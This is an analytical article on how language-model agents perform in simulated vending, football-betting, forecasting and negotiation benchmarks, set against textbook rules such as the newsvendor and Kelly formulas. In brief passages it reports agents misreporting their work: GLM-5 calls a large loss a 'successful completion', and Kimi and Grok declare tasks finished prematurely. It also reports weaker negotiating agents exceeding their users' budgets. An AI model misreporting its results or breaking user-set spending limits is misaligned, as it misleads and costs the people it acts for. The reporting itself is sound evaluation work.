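Vending-Bench ranks models against one another, but its only outside standard is its designers' estimate of what a good strategy could earn. *AutoVend*, a benchmark from October 2026 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a firmer standard, a simple program built on a stocking rule from operations textbooks. It compares this program with five language models, each running a network of 20 vending machines.

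The stocking rule estimates probabilities, weighs a possible gain against a possible loss and picks the option with the higher expected value, which is what many choice tests reward. Comparing the models with it therefore helps test whether performance on those tests carries over to managing money. All five models are reasoning models, and each ran at its highest reasoning effort. Only GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than the rule.

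### How much to stock

Suppose a product costs 3 yuan, sells for 5 and is worthless if nobody buys it. Stocking one unit too few costs the seller 2 yuan in lost profit, and stocking one too many costs 3. It pays to add another unit as long as

(chance that it sells) × 2 > (chance that it doesn't) × 3

The two sides are equal when the chance that it doesn't sell is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The seller should therefore stock up to the 40th percentile of demand, the level that demand stays below 40% of the time. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 95 units. In general, the right percentile is

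(cost of one too few) / (cost of one too few + cost of one too many)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

The stocking target is much higher if unsold units can be sold later. AutoVend charges 0.03 yuan a day to store a unit in the warehouse, or 0.21 yuan a week. If that is the only cost of stocking one unit too many, the percentile rises to 2/2.21, or about 90%, and the target rises to about 126 units.

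Recognising which case applies matters more than calculating the target exactly. For the perishable product, stocking 95 units gives an expected profit of about 161 yuan. Stocking the average demand of 100 lowers this by little more than 1 yuan, but stocking 126 lowers it to about 117.

AutoVend's program estimates the average and variability of demand from the last 30 days of sales, then sets stock targets by weighing lost sales against storage and spoilage. It orders enough to bring the units in stock and on the way up to the target. If the target is 126 units, with 40 in stock and 30 on the way, it orders 56. It restocks the machines weekly, chooses products by how well they have sold, and tests small price changes to find which raise gross profit. It uses only information that was also available to the models.

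The newsvendor problem can also serve as a short test. People tend to order too close to average demand, and *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests language models for the same habit over 20 rounds. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found it in GPT-4, whose orders were up to 70% further from the best order than people's were, while GPT-4o came close to the best order. The biases persisted even when the prompt gave the formula for the best order.

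Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's results to overthinking and describe a "paradox of intelligence". They tested only three models, none of them a reasoning model, so they can't separate the effect of sophistication from the other differences between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Twenty sites and hidden demand

Each model starts with 40,000 yuan, empty machines and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It has 180 simulated days to increase its net assets, which are its cash plus its unexpired stock, valued at cost. The machines stand in places such as factories, universities, apartment buildings, hotels and offices, whose customers differ in what they like and how much they care about price.

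Orders normally take three days to reach a shared warehouse. Moving goods from there into a machine requires a site visit, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Fixed fees add 80 yuan a day for the whole network. Products expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse, and selling an expired one brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

At a profit of 2 yuan per unit, a visit is worthwhile only if it leads to at least 18 extra sales. The model therefore has to decide when to visit as well as how much to stock. Waiting for a fuller load risks leaving the machine empty.

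The simulation never reveals demand directly, so a model has less information than Ge and colleagues' payoff histories provide. If a machine sells all eight of its cans of a drink, customers may have wanted eight or fifteen.

A model that stocks too little can also mistake the resulting low sales for low demand. Fuller machines attract more customers, and in the simulation, each product in a quarter-full machine has half the appeal it would have in a full one. The prompt includes the general point that fuller machines sell faster, but no numbers.

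Shi and colleagues based simulated demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. In a test on eight weeks of held-out data, the simulation came within 0.7% of the total number of units sold. But they chose how demand responds to prices without checking it against data, so the results on pricing are less certain than those on stocking.

### One model beat the rule

The table gives averages over three runs per model. Net assets are in thousands of yuan, with the standard deviation between runs. The pricing error is the expected gross profit, in yuan per machine per day, that a model gave up by not charging the best prices for the goods on its shelves.

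| | Net assets | Pricing error | Stock wasted | How full the machines were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 ± 34 | 30.18 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Textbook rule | 211 | 4.32 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 ± 17 | 2.45 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 ± 27 | 4.22 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 ± 11 | 1.32 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 ± 42 | 3.29 | 0.60% | 42% |

Every run made a profit. Not counting the initial 40,000 yuan, GPT-6.1 Sol made 58% more than the rule, while Kimi K3 made only 30% as much.

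Three runs are too few to rank GLM-5.3-Flash against DeepSeek, or Sonnet against Kimi. The comparison with the rule is more reliable, because all three GPT runs beat the rule and none of the other twelve did. The rule's result varied little, averaging 209,000 yuan across three random seeds with a standard deviation of about 2,000. But all the models' runs used the same simulated world and seed, and different sites or costs might favour different models.

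The wide range of results shows that reasoning training and high effort don't guarantee competent stock management, even though the rule's arithmetic is much easier than the mathematics these models can do. But the experiment can't show how much either contributes, because it included no conversational models or lower effort settings.

It also gives little evidence about the effect of model size. The two Flash models, which are their makers' smaller versions judging by their names, finished ahead of Sonnet and Kimi on average, but models from different companies also differ in training, so size may not explain the result.

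### Good parts that did not add up

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest pricing error and the least waste of any model, but it made only 37% as much profit as the textbook stocking rule. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of site-days (one site-day is one machine on one day). Sonnet and Kimi both left machines empty while the warehouse held products that belonged in them.

Sonnet's good scores may partly result from how little it kept in its machines. A machine with little stock can't waste much, and bad prices add little to the pricing error because it counts only the goods on the shelf. The newsvendor rule suggests that Sonnet was too cautious, because storing a unit cost so little compared with losing a sale. The textbook program kept its machines twice as full and wasted almost exactly the same amount.

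GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, earned the most despite having by far the worst pricing error, which cost it about 109,000 yuan in gross profit over 20 machines and 180 days. Full machines can't explain an error that large, since DeepSeek's were nearly as full and its error was only 4.22. GPT made up for the loss by choosing better products than the other models and keeping them in stock, but it often put them in the wrong places. By the researchers' measure of product choice, its arrangement fell 7% short of the best distribution of the same products among the sites, compared with 3% for the rule.

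These results would put Sonnet first and GPT last on a choice test that measured only how well a model picks the best price for a given product. In the simulation, keeping the machines stocked mattered more than pricing.

### Slower growth and repeated mistakes

If the models were learning about their customers, one might expect profits to rise over time. Shi and colleagues found that daily growth was slower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. DeepSeek's gross profit increased, but higher warehouse and visit costs cancelled out most of the gain.

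This doesn't prove that the models failed to learn, because weather, holidays and leftover stock also differed between the two periods. The records of individual runs give more direct evidence, though the researchers chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often such mistakes occurred:

- DeepSeek visited a campus machine on two consecutive days, although it had earned only 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four units.
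- Kimi ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. One product in the bundle had sold nothing in that time, and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it, which cost about 65 yuan a day to store. Kimi ordered another 80.
- On day 170 of another run, Kimi tried to restock seven sites, and the simulator rejected all 49 of its instructions. Kimi had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units but hadn't checked whether they included the products it wanted.
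- GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake, then made the same one five days later.

DeepSeek would almost certainly have refused if a prompt had offered it a profit of about 5 yuan for 35 yuan, but in AutoVend it had to work out for itself that the visit wasn't worth the cost.

### Why a simple rule is hard to beat

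One advantage of the program is that it never skips a product or a site. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of attention in a simulated supermarket. In their best runs, the seven models each looked into or managed between one and eight products a day, compared with 38 for a hand-written policy that could see some hidden information. The models missed between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the chances to act on products that were selling fast or had run out. RetailBench tested only one model from each company, so its results don't show the effect of model size.

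The models in AutoVend used their tools at very different rates, from about three times a day for Kimi to about 22 for GPT-6.1 Sol. More frequent use didn't guarantee higher earnings, since DeepSeek used its tools three times as often as GLM-5.3-Flash without earning more.

The harness may also have limited the models. They could query their sales database but not run their own programs, so they couldn't write the stocking rule as code and run it every week. The people who wrote the rule also knew what kind of business it would face. A fairer test of judgment would give the models the rule's recommendations and let them decide when to deviate. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tried such combinations on other stocking problems and found that textbook algorithms and language models did better together than either did alone.

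### Size and effort in two online shops

Two other simulations from 2026 offer closer comparisons. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for a year, three times with each of two harnesses. The basic harness, ReAct, offers only the shop's tools, while Hermes adds code, planning and better memory. Judging by their names, two companies each supplied a larger and a smaller model. The table gives their final net assets in thousands of yuan. Each run started with 3,000 yuan.

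| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, basic harness | 6.6 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Hermes | 16.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max and Plus, basic harness | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max and Plus, Hermes | 59.5 | 29.4 |

The smaller DeepSeek model earned more than the larger one with both harnesses. The larger Qwen model earned twice as much as the smaller one with Hermes, but the two tied with the basic harness. Its lead with Hermes is uncertain, because its three runs had a standard deviation of about 33,000 yuan. Across the eight models, Hermes raised average net assets by 53%, so in this simulation the harness made a bigger and more consistent difference than size.

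*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares levels of reasoning effort. Its models start with 100,000 yuan and run up to four online shops for a year. At "high" effort, GLM 5.2 finished with an average of 301,000 yuan over five runs (standard deviation 124,000). At "max", the higher setting, it finished with 115,000 (standard deviation 71,000). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

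In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 also earned less at its highest setting, possibly in part because of the fee for output tokens. A fee can't explain GLM's result, because E-Commerce Bench doesn't charge for thinking. At max effort, GLM sent about 20% of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers, compared with 2% at high effort. The extra loss was at most about 36,000 yuan, too little to explain the whole gap directly, although money lost early in the year also couldn't be spent on stock later. GLM took more turns at max effort too, so like Opus 4.8 it may have lost more of its earlier history.

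E-Commerce Bench does not cleanly compare model sizes, but its results for Anthropic's models are nearly the reverse of those in Vending-Bench. At maximum effort, Fable 5, from the more expensive tier, averaged 805,000 yuan, Opus 4.8 averaged 498,000 and Opus 4.7 averaged 259,000. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both earned less than Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7 kept the skills that had helped it there, but they were worth less in E-Commerce Bench. Of the 18 models tested, it bargained best and lost the smallest share of its spending to fraud. The highest earner, however, was GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned 100,000 yuan into 1.4 million while sending 18% of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. Even if a model's skills carry over to another simulated shop, it may not be as profitable there.

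## Betting through a football season: KellyBench

KellyBench, which the London start-up General Reasoning released in April 2026, has language models bet through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. The shops in the earlier simulations could make a profit from rough estimates of demand, but a bettor makes money from a bookmaker only by judging some probabilities better than the bookmaker does. KellyBench tests this skill and the ability to decide how much to stake. All five models in the main results lost money on average, and only 3 of their 25 runs made a profit.

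### How the task works

Each model starts with £100,000 of play money and tries to grow it as much as possible by the end of the season. It receives past results and odds, along with detailed statistics on teams and players. It can write and run its own programs but can't go online. On each matchday, it sees the fixtures and odds and bets on a home win, a draw, an away win or the number of goals. It then gets the results and updated statistics before the next matchday. A run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

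The five models are from early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. All five ran at maximum reasoning effort. General Reasoning's results include no conversational models, lower effort settings or models matched in size, so they can't show what size or reasoning training contributes to performance.

Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported that the first version covered eight models. General Reasoning later raised the number of runs per model from three to five and dropped three models. Two of the three dropped models were Arcee's Trinity, which had placed no bets in two of its three runs, and Grok 4.20, which had declared the task complete too early in two runs and gone bankrupt in the other.

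### The Kelly rule

The benchmark takes its name from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs who published a rule for sizing bets in 1956. Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r pounds for each pound staked. The bettor should stake this share of its money:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

The top of the fraction is the expected profit per pound staked. If it is zero or negative, the bettor should stay out.

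The rule comes from choosing the f that maximises the average logarithm of the bettor's money after the bet:

p × log(1 + rf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, as in Bernoulli's example of the lottery ticket. A Kelly bettor therefore maximises expected utility, with a particular aversion to risk, rather than expected value. For the earlier bet with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it, the Kelly stake is (2 × 0.5 − 0.5)/2, or 25% of current wealth. After five wins in ten such bets, the Kelly bettor has 1.8 times its starting money.

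KellyBench uses the same standard. After each matchday, the model's score is the logarithm of its new bankroll divided by its old one.

### The right stake on a wrong belief

The rule needs the true probability of a win, which a bettor has to estimate. Suppose the decimal odds on a team are 2.5, so a winning £1 bet returns £2.50 including the stake, and r is 1.5. A model that follows the rule and estimates the team's chance at 50% will stake (1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or one sixth of its money. If the true chance is 40%, the bet only breaks even on average, and the correct stake is zero.

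Each win multiplies the model's money by 1.25, and each loss multiplies it by 0.833. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per run. If the true chance of winning is 40%, 115 such bets would typically bring 46 wins and 69 losses, leaving about 10% of the starting money. The table shows the typical amount left after 115 bets, as a multiple of the starting money.

| Stake each time | The belief is right (50%) | The belief is wrong (40%) |
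|---|---|---|
| One sixth, the full Kelly stake | 10 | 0.10 |
| A quarter of that | 2.8 | 0.86 |

The model's arithmetic is correct, and accepting the bet would be the right answer on a choice test that stated a 50% chance.

*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) explains that bettors stake too much when they put estimates into the formula in place of true probabilities. The most popular remedy is "fractional Kelly", staking only a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends. One statistical reason for doing this, described in *Optimal Betting* (2025), is that a smaller stake can be equivalent to a full stake based on a more cautious estimate. In the example, a quarter of the Kelly stake is what full Kelly bettors would stake if they believed the chance was 42.5%, a quarter of the way from the bookmaker's 40% to the model's own 50%.

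Betting less limits the losses from a bad bet but does not make the bet worth taking. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) gives an example in which halving the stakes stops a trader from overbetting on one outcome, but the trader still puts some money on a losing one.

### Returns over the season

The last column in this table shows how much worse the models' forecasts were than the market's on the bets the models placed, measured by log loss. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster that gave the result a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it 40% scores 0.92.

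| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average bets | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

Six runs ended with no money left: three by Gemini, two by Kimi and one by GLM. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus could easily be chance, but both did clearly better than Kimi.

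A model could have beaten all five averages by betting a penny on each matchday. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't outperform the market, then placed £0.01 bets on 60% of matchdays and kept most of its money.

### Forecasts worse than the market's

General Reasoning considers bad forecasts the main cause of the losses, and the results support this, since models with worse forecasts lost more. In the worked example, mistaking a 40% chance for 50% raises log loss by 0.020 on average. So the best two models' forecasts were off by roughly that much, and they avoided the 90% loss that full Kelly stakes would typically have caused because they bet small amounts.

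Newly promoted teams caused many of the errors. Luton Town hadn't played in the top division since 1992, so the Premier League data contained no matches for them. In 22 of 25 runs, the model had no general way of handling such teams. In one GLM run, the model identified its apparent advantage on Luton as false and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams, Burnley and Sheffield United.

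On the opening matchday, Burnley played Manchester City, the reigning champions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's forecasting program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the bookmaker's odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. The Kelly stake at that 40.1% probability is about 32% of the bankroll. Opus bet a quarter of that stake, or £17 of its actual £220 bankroll (General Reasoning scales its published figures up to £100,000). It also bet £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than three goals. City won 3–0, so Opus lost all £28.

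The larger models of 2023 and 2024 did better than smaller ones on questions about beliefs, but those questions supplied the facts needed to answer them. In KellyBench, the model has to notice that a 40% chance for Burnley is absurd. In several runs, Opus noticed such errors but bet anyway, reasoning that it should follow its forecasting program.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Because the models might remember the season's results, General Reasoning told them to follow a rules-based strategy. It threatened to ban them from betting and wipe out their bankroll if they didn't. Overruling the program because a forecast looked silly might have seemed to break that rule. But a model could still have changed the program for all promoted teams, or limited how far any forecast could depart from the odds.

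### Stakes that didn't follow the stated rule

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning. In 9 of 25 runs, however, the model used no principled method to set its stakes, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when betting.

In the most expensive case, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but kept formatting its tool calls incorrectly, sending the same broken command about 50 times. One malformed call then put 98% of its money on Burnley against Luton. This was a failure to operate the software and has little to do with the model's attitude to risk.

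Not following the Kelly rule mattered less in other cases. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly at length and then staked a flat percentage of its bankroll, usually 4 to 8%, yet it had the best average return. In Gemini's only profitable run, the code calculated every stake from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll, so the model could not reinvest its winnings. Since most forecasts were worse than the market's, full Kelly stakes would often have lost money faster.

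The simple form of the rule also covers only one bet at a time. One Gemini run placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, together worth 38% of its bankroll, and never recovered.

### No revision after losses

In many runs, the model built a forecasting program before the season and never changed it, even though new data arrived after every matchday. Average losses were 11.1% in runs where the model kept adapting, 49.6% where it adapted partly, and 70.0% where it didn't adapt.

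These averages exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because most of the adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Opus, which also made better forecasts. Comparing runs of the same model is fairer. The only Gemini run that retrained its forecasts returned 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%, though a single run could have been lucky. Opus's best run doesn't fit this pattern, since it made 21.5% without adapting. Neither does GPT-5.4's worst run, which was one of the most adaptive and switched among four betting rules according to which had recently done best.

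A few bad weekends don't justify abandoning a betting strategy, though losing for most of a season does. For a full Kelly bettor at fair odds, the share of money left equals the probability of the results so far under the bettor's own forecasts, divided by their probability under the market's. In the worked example, a model with 10% of its money left has seen results that were ten times as likely under the market's forecasts as under its own. If it originally considered both equally plausible, it should now give its own forecasts about a 9% chance of being right. After 30 bets, however, it would typically still have 55% of its money, which is less than two-to-one evidence against its forecasts.

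Some models correctly identified their mistakes but didn't fix them. In its best run, GLM-5 wrote three documents criticising its own strategy. It correctly concluded that it was wrong to assume a fixed 25% chance of a draw and that it overestimated home teams, but it corrected neither problem. In another run, it described a loss of more than half its money as a "successful completion". Kimi declared the season over 39 times in one run while its bankroll kept falling.

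In the Opus run that lost money on Burnley, the model made a useful revision to its forecasting method. It found that its forecasts depended too heavily on how often home teams win, and replaced them with a blend of a goal-scoring model and the bookmaker's odds. Its bankroll, which had fallen from £220 to £135, ended the season at £219.

### The expert rubric

A good strategy can still lose money in a hard market, so General Reasoning asked people who had worked at leading betting funds to help write a rubric of 45 criteria, worth 52 points. A strategy earns points for steps such as staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, treating promoted teams separately, and checking whether an apparently profitable pattern is just chance.

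Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rubric score, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%, GLM-5 with 17.3%, Kimi with 12.7% and Gemini with 8.8%. Runs with higher scores tended to have better returns, though the relationship was moderate. About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 5 or fewer. Part of this link is expected, because careful staking earns points on the rubric and also directly protects against bankruptcy.

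General Reasoning also tried to improve Opus's results by giving it a research report and more than 30 academic papers on football forecasting and betting. In a second version, it also replaced the harness with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Each version had three runs, and the average final bankroll fell in both. Opus read the report but not all the papers, and the reading didn't improve its rubric score. It mainly led Opus to use the Dixon-Coles model more, a 1997 forecasting method that specialists now consider outdated.

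Opus received the rubric in three further runs. Its score rose to 55.0%, and its average loss shrank to 0.7%. This suggests that choosing a good strategy was a larger obstacle than carrying one out, since Opus could follow much of the rubric once it had it. The financial gain is less certain. Returns in Opus's original five runs ranged from −44.7% to +21.5%, so three runs could average ten points higher by luck alone.

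### Is the task too hard?

The bookmaker's odds include a margin of about 5.3%, so bettors with no insight lose about 5% of the money they stake. General Reasoning argues that this doesn't undermine the results because the models typically lost more than 10%. But those losses are a share of the starting money, which a model can stake many times over. Someone who bets 2% of their money 200 times without any insight should expect to lose about 18%. The margin could therefore explain losses as large as those of GPT-5.4 and Opus, though continuing to place large bets without an advantage is still a mistake.

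The market is also very efficient. KellyBench uses the odds from just before kick-off, when bookmakers may know about a late injury that isn't in the model's data, so even a good forecaster can fail to beat them. However, a model can include the odds in its own forecast, which brings in much of the missing information.

Models must place at least one bet before moving to the next matchday, even if they see no good ones. This requirement matters little because the bet can be a penny.

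The most serious limit is that all 25 runs cover the same season. That season had unusually many goals (3.28 per match against a historical average of 2.67) and unusually few draws (82 instead of about 97). Anyone who bet on draws because past seasons had more of them would have lost in every run. When the researchers resampled Opus's daily results to simulate other possible outcomes, Opus made a profit in about a third of the simulated seasons.

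People did slightly better than the models. A person with two years' experience of football modelling had a week to prepare and made 5.1%, but placed only 39 bets and, by their own forecasts, had a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A simple Dixon-Coles program lost 15.4%, a smaller loss than three of the five models had.

The models might also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the Burnley match but followed its forecasts instead. Memory would normally raise returns, so it can't explain the losses, but it could make a future model's profits meaningless.

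### Newer models at the 2026 World Cup

A live test avoids that problem. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI systems with web search forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. The systems could stake up to $100 of virtual money on each match. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are newer than those in KellyBench. The Brier score in the table measures the squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better, as with log loss.

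| | Brier score | Log loss | Return on money staked | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – |

Ding and colleagues conclude that no model beat the market. That is true by Brier score, but by log loss Grok and Claude were very slightly ahead. All four models were close to the market because their forecasts largely followed the odds. This left them little room to be badly wrong, unlike the KellyBench runs that relied on their own programs.

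Three of the models made money, but so did the much simpler strategy of staking $100 on the favourite in every match. That strategy returned 10% because favourites won more often than their odds implied, so the models' profits are weak evidence of skill. The favourites' success in this tournament also hurt Claude's results, because Claude made many of its bets on draws and underdogs. Its forecasts were about as good as the market's, so its loss came from which bets it chose and how much it staked. Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident. That can make sense if the odds on an outsider are generous enough, but these bets lost money.

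The World Cup test provides a new $100 for each match, whatever happened before, so it doesn't involve managing a bankroll. Gemini staked an average of $84 per match and still finished ahead. A bettor who staked 84% of their bankroll each time would have 0.4% of it left after three losses in a row.

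## Large and small models bargaining for real goods: Project Deal

The simulated shops and the football season involved no real goods and offered few clean comparisons of larger and smaller models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of size. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. In part of the experiment, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The Opus agents closed more deals at better prices, and people whose agents ran on Haiku did not seem to notice that they had done worse.

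### Four markets for the same goods

Sixty-nine Anthropic employees in San Francisco volunteered. Each had $100 to spend, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions.

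The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging software. A program called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They could not consult their owners.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Opus. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Haiku. Some people therefore had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the two models representing the same person.

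Anthropic honoured the deals from only one market, in which all the agents ran on Opus. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to exchange the goods. The sales in the mixed markets were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent. The lack of real stakes in those markets probably had little effect on the bargaining, because the owners could not intervene and did not learn which market counted until the end.

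### What Opus gained

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The intervals are approximate and follow from Anthropic's p-values.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
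| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

Two extra deals is a large effect, since the average participant in the honoured market took part in about 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales. The price effects are about a fifth of the median price ($12) or an eighth of the mean ($20.05), but their intervals are wide, so the true price advantage could be trivial or almost twice the estimate. The difference in the chance of selling an item was not statistically significant.

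A simpler comparison supports the result for sellers. In both mixed markets, the same 44 items sold, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. The Opus agents got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011). For example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, above its $60 asking price, after several agents bid. A Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35, below its $40 asking price.

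These figures measure an advantage over other agents, so not all agents could have it at once. If a seller gets $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more, and an agent that reaches a bargain first prevents another from getting it.

Anthropic also warns that the price estimates may exaggerate Opus's bargaining skill. It could not randomise which sales took place, and Opus may have been better at finding eager buyers. The unadjusted averages are even harder to interpret, because Haiku and Opus buyers probably bought different goods. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimated effect for buyers.

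### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants told their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to start with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. The items that did sell went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set much higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.778).

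Two problems weaken Anthropic's evidence that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. For buyers who asked for hard bargaining, the interval runs from paying about $3.30 less to paying $4.40 more, so the instruction could have saved them as much as having Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

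### Why users may not have noticed

In a survey after the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not significant.

Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey can't establish whether some users could tell the difference between the models' results.

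A difference of $2.50 is also hard to notice in a single sale, because someone who gets $10 for an old lamp has no obvious way to know that another agent would have got $12.50. The same would be true of much larger differences if users saw only their own agents' deals.

### Is it an effect of size?

Random assignment shows that the choice of model caused the difference, but it doesn't show that model size was the cause, because Opus and Haiku may also differ in their training.

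The task was also narrow. The agents haggled in short exchanges, using prices and preferences from the interviews, and did not have to restock a shop or forecast demand. This pair of models also has no matching choice test. Ge and colleagues included Haiku 4.5 in their experiment with gambles, but not Opus 4.5.

Experiments with open models give better evidence about the effect of model size. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses, using real retail prices. They tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against one another and against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Against both sets of opponents, the larger versions generally obtained bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers.

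They also measured what a weak agent costs its user. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Against R1 as the buyer, three weaker sellers gave more away:

| Seller | Average discount | Change in sales revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

The average loss of revenue was 9.5%. The percentage loss of profit would be larger, because the goods cost the seller the same whatever the selling price. As buyers, the weaker models paid only 1 to 2% more than R1 did. In Project Deal, by contrast, Opus's advantage was about the same for buyers and sellers.

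Weaker models also broke their users' limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and ended up paying more than the list price. Larger models could also disclose their budgets. In Project Deal, an Opus agent looking for a bicycle said in its public post that it had up to $100, but it still got one for $65 after the seller asked for $75.

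### How stronger models get better prices

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each seller had a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum. The researchers measured how much of the gap between those prices each side captured. If the seller's minimum is $100 and the buyer's maximum is $200, a price of $177 gives the seller 77% of the gap.

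| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

The deal rates cover only cases where a price acceptable to both sides existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the cheaper Flash in both roles, in line with Project Deal. But Ge and colleagues classed Pro as a reasoning model and Flash as a conversational one, so size may not be the only difference.

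Much of o3's advantage as a seller seems to come from its opening price. It started at about three times its minimum, while the other sellers started at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly enough to close the sale. As a buyer, Flash used about two-thirds of its remaining room to raise its offer in each round, yet it paid more and closed fewer deals than any other buyer.

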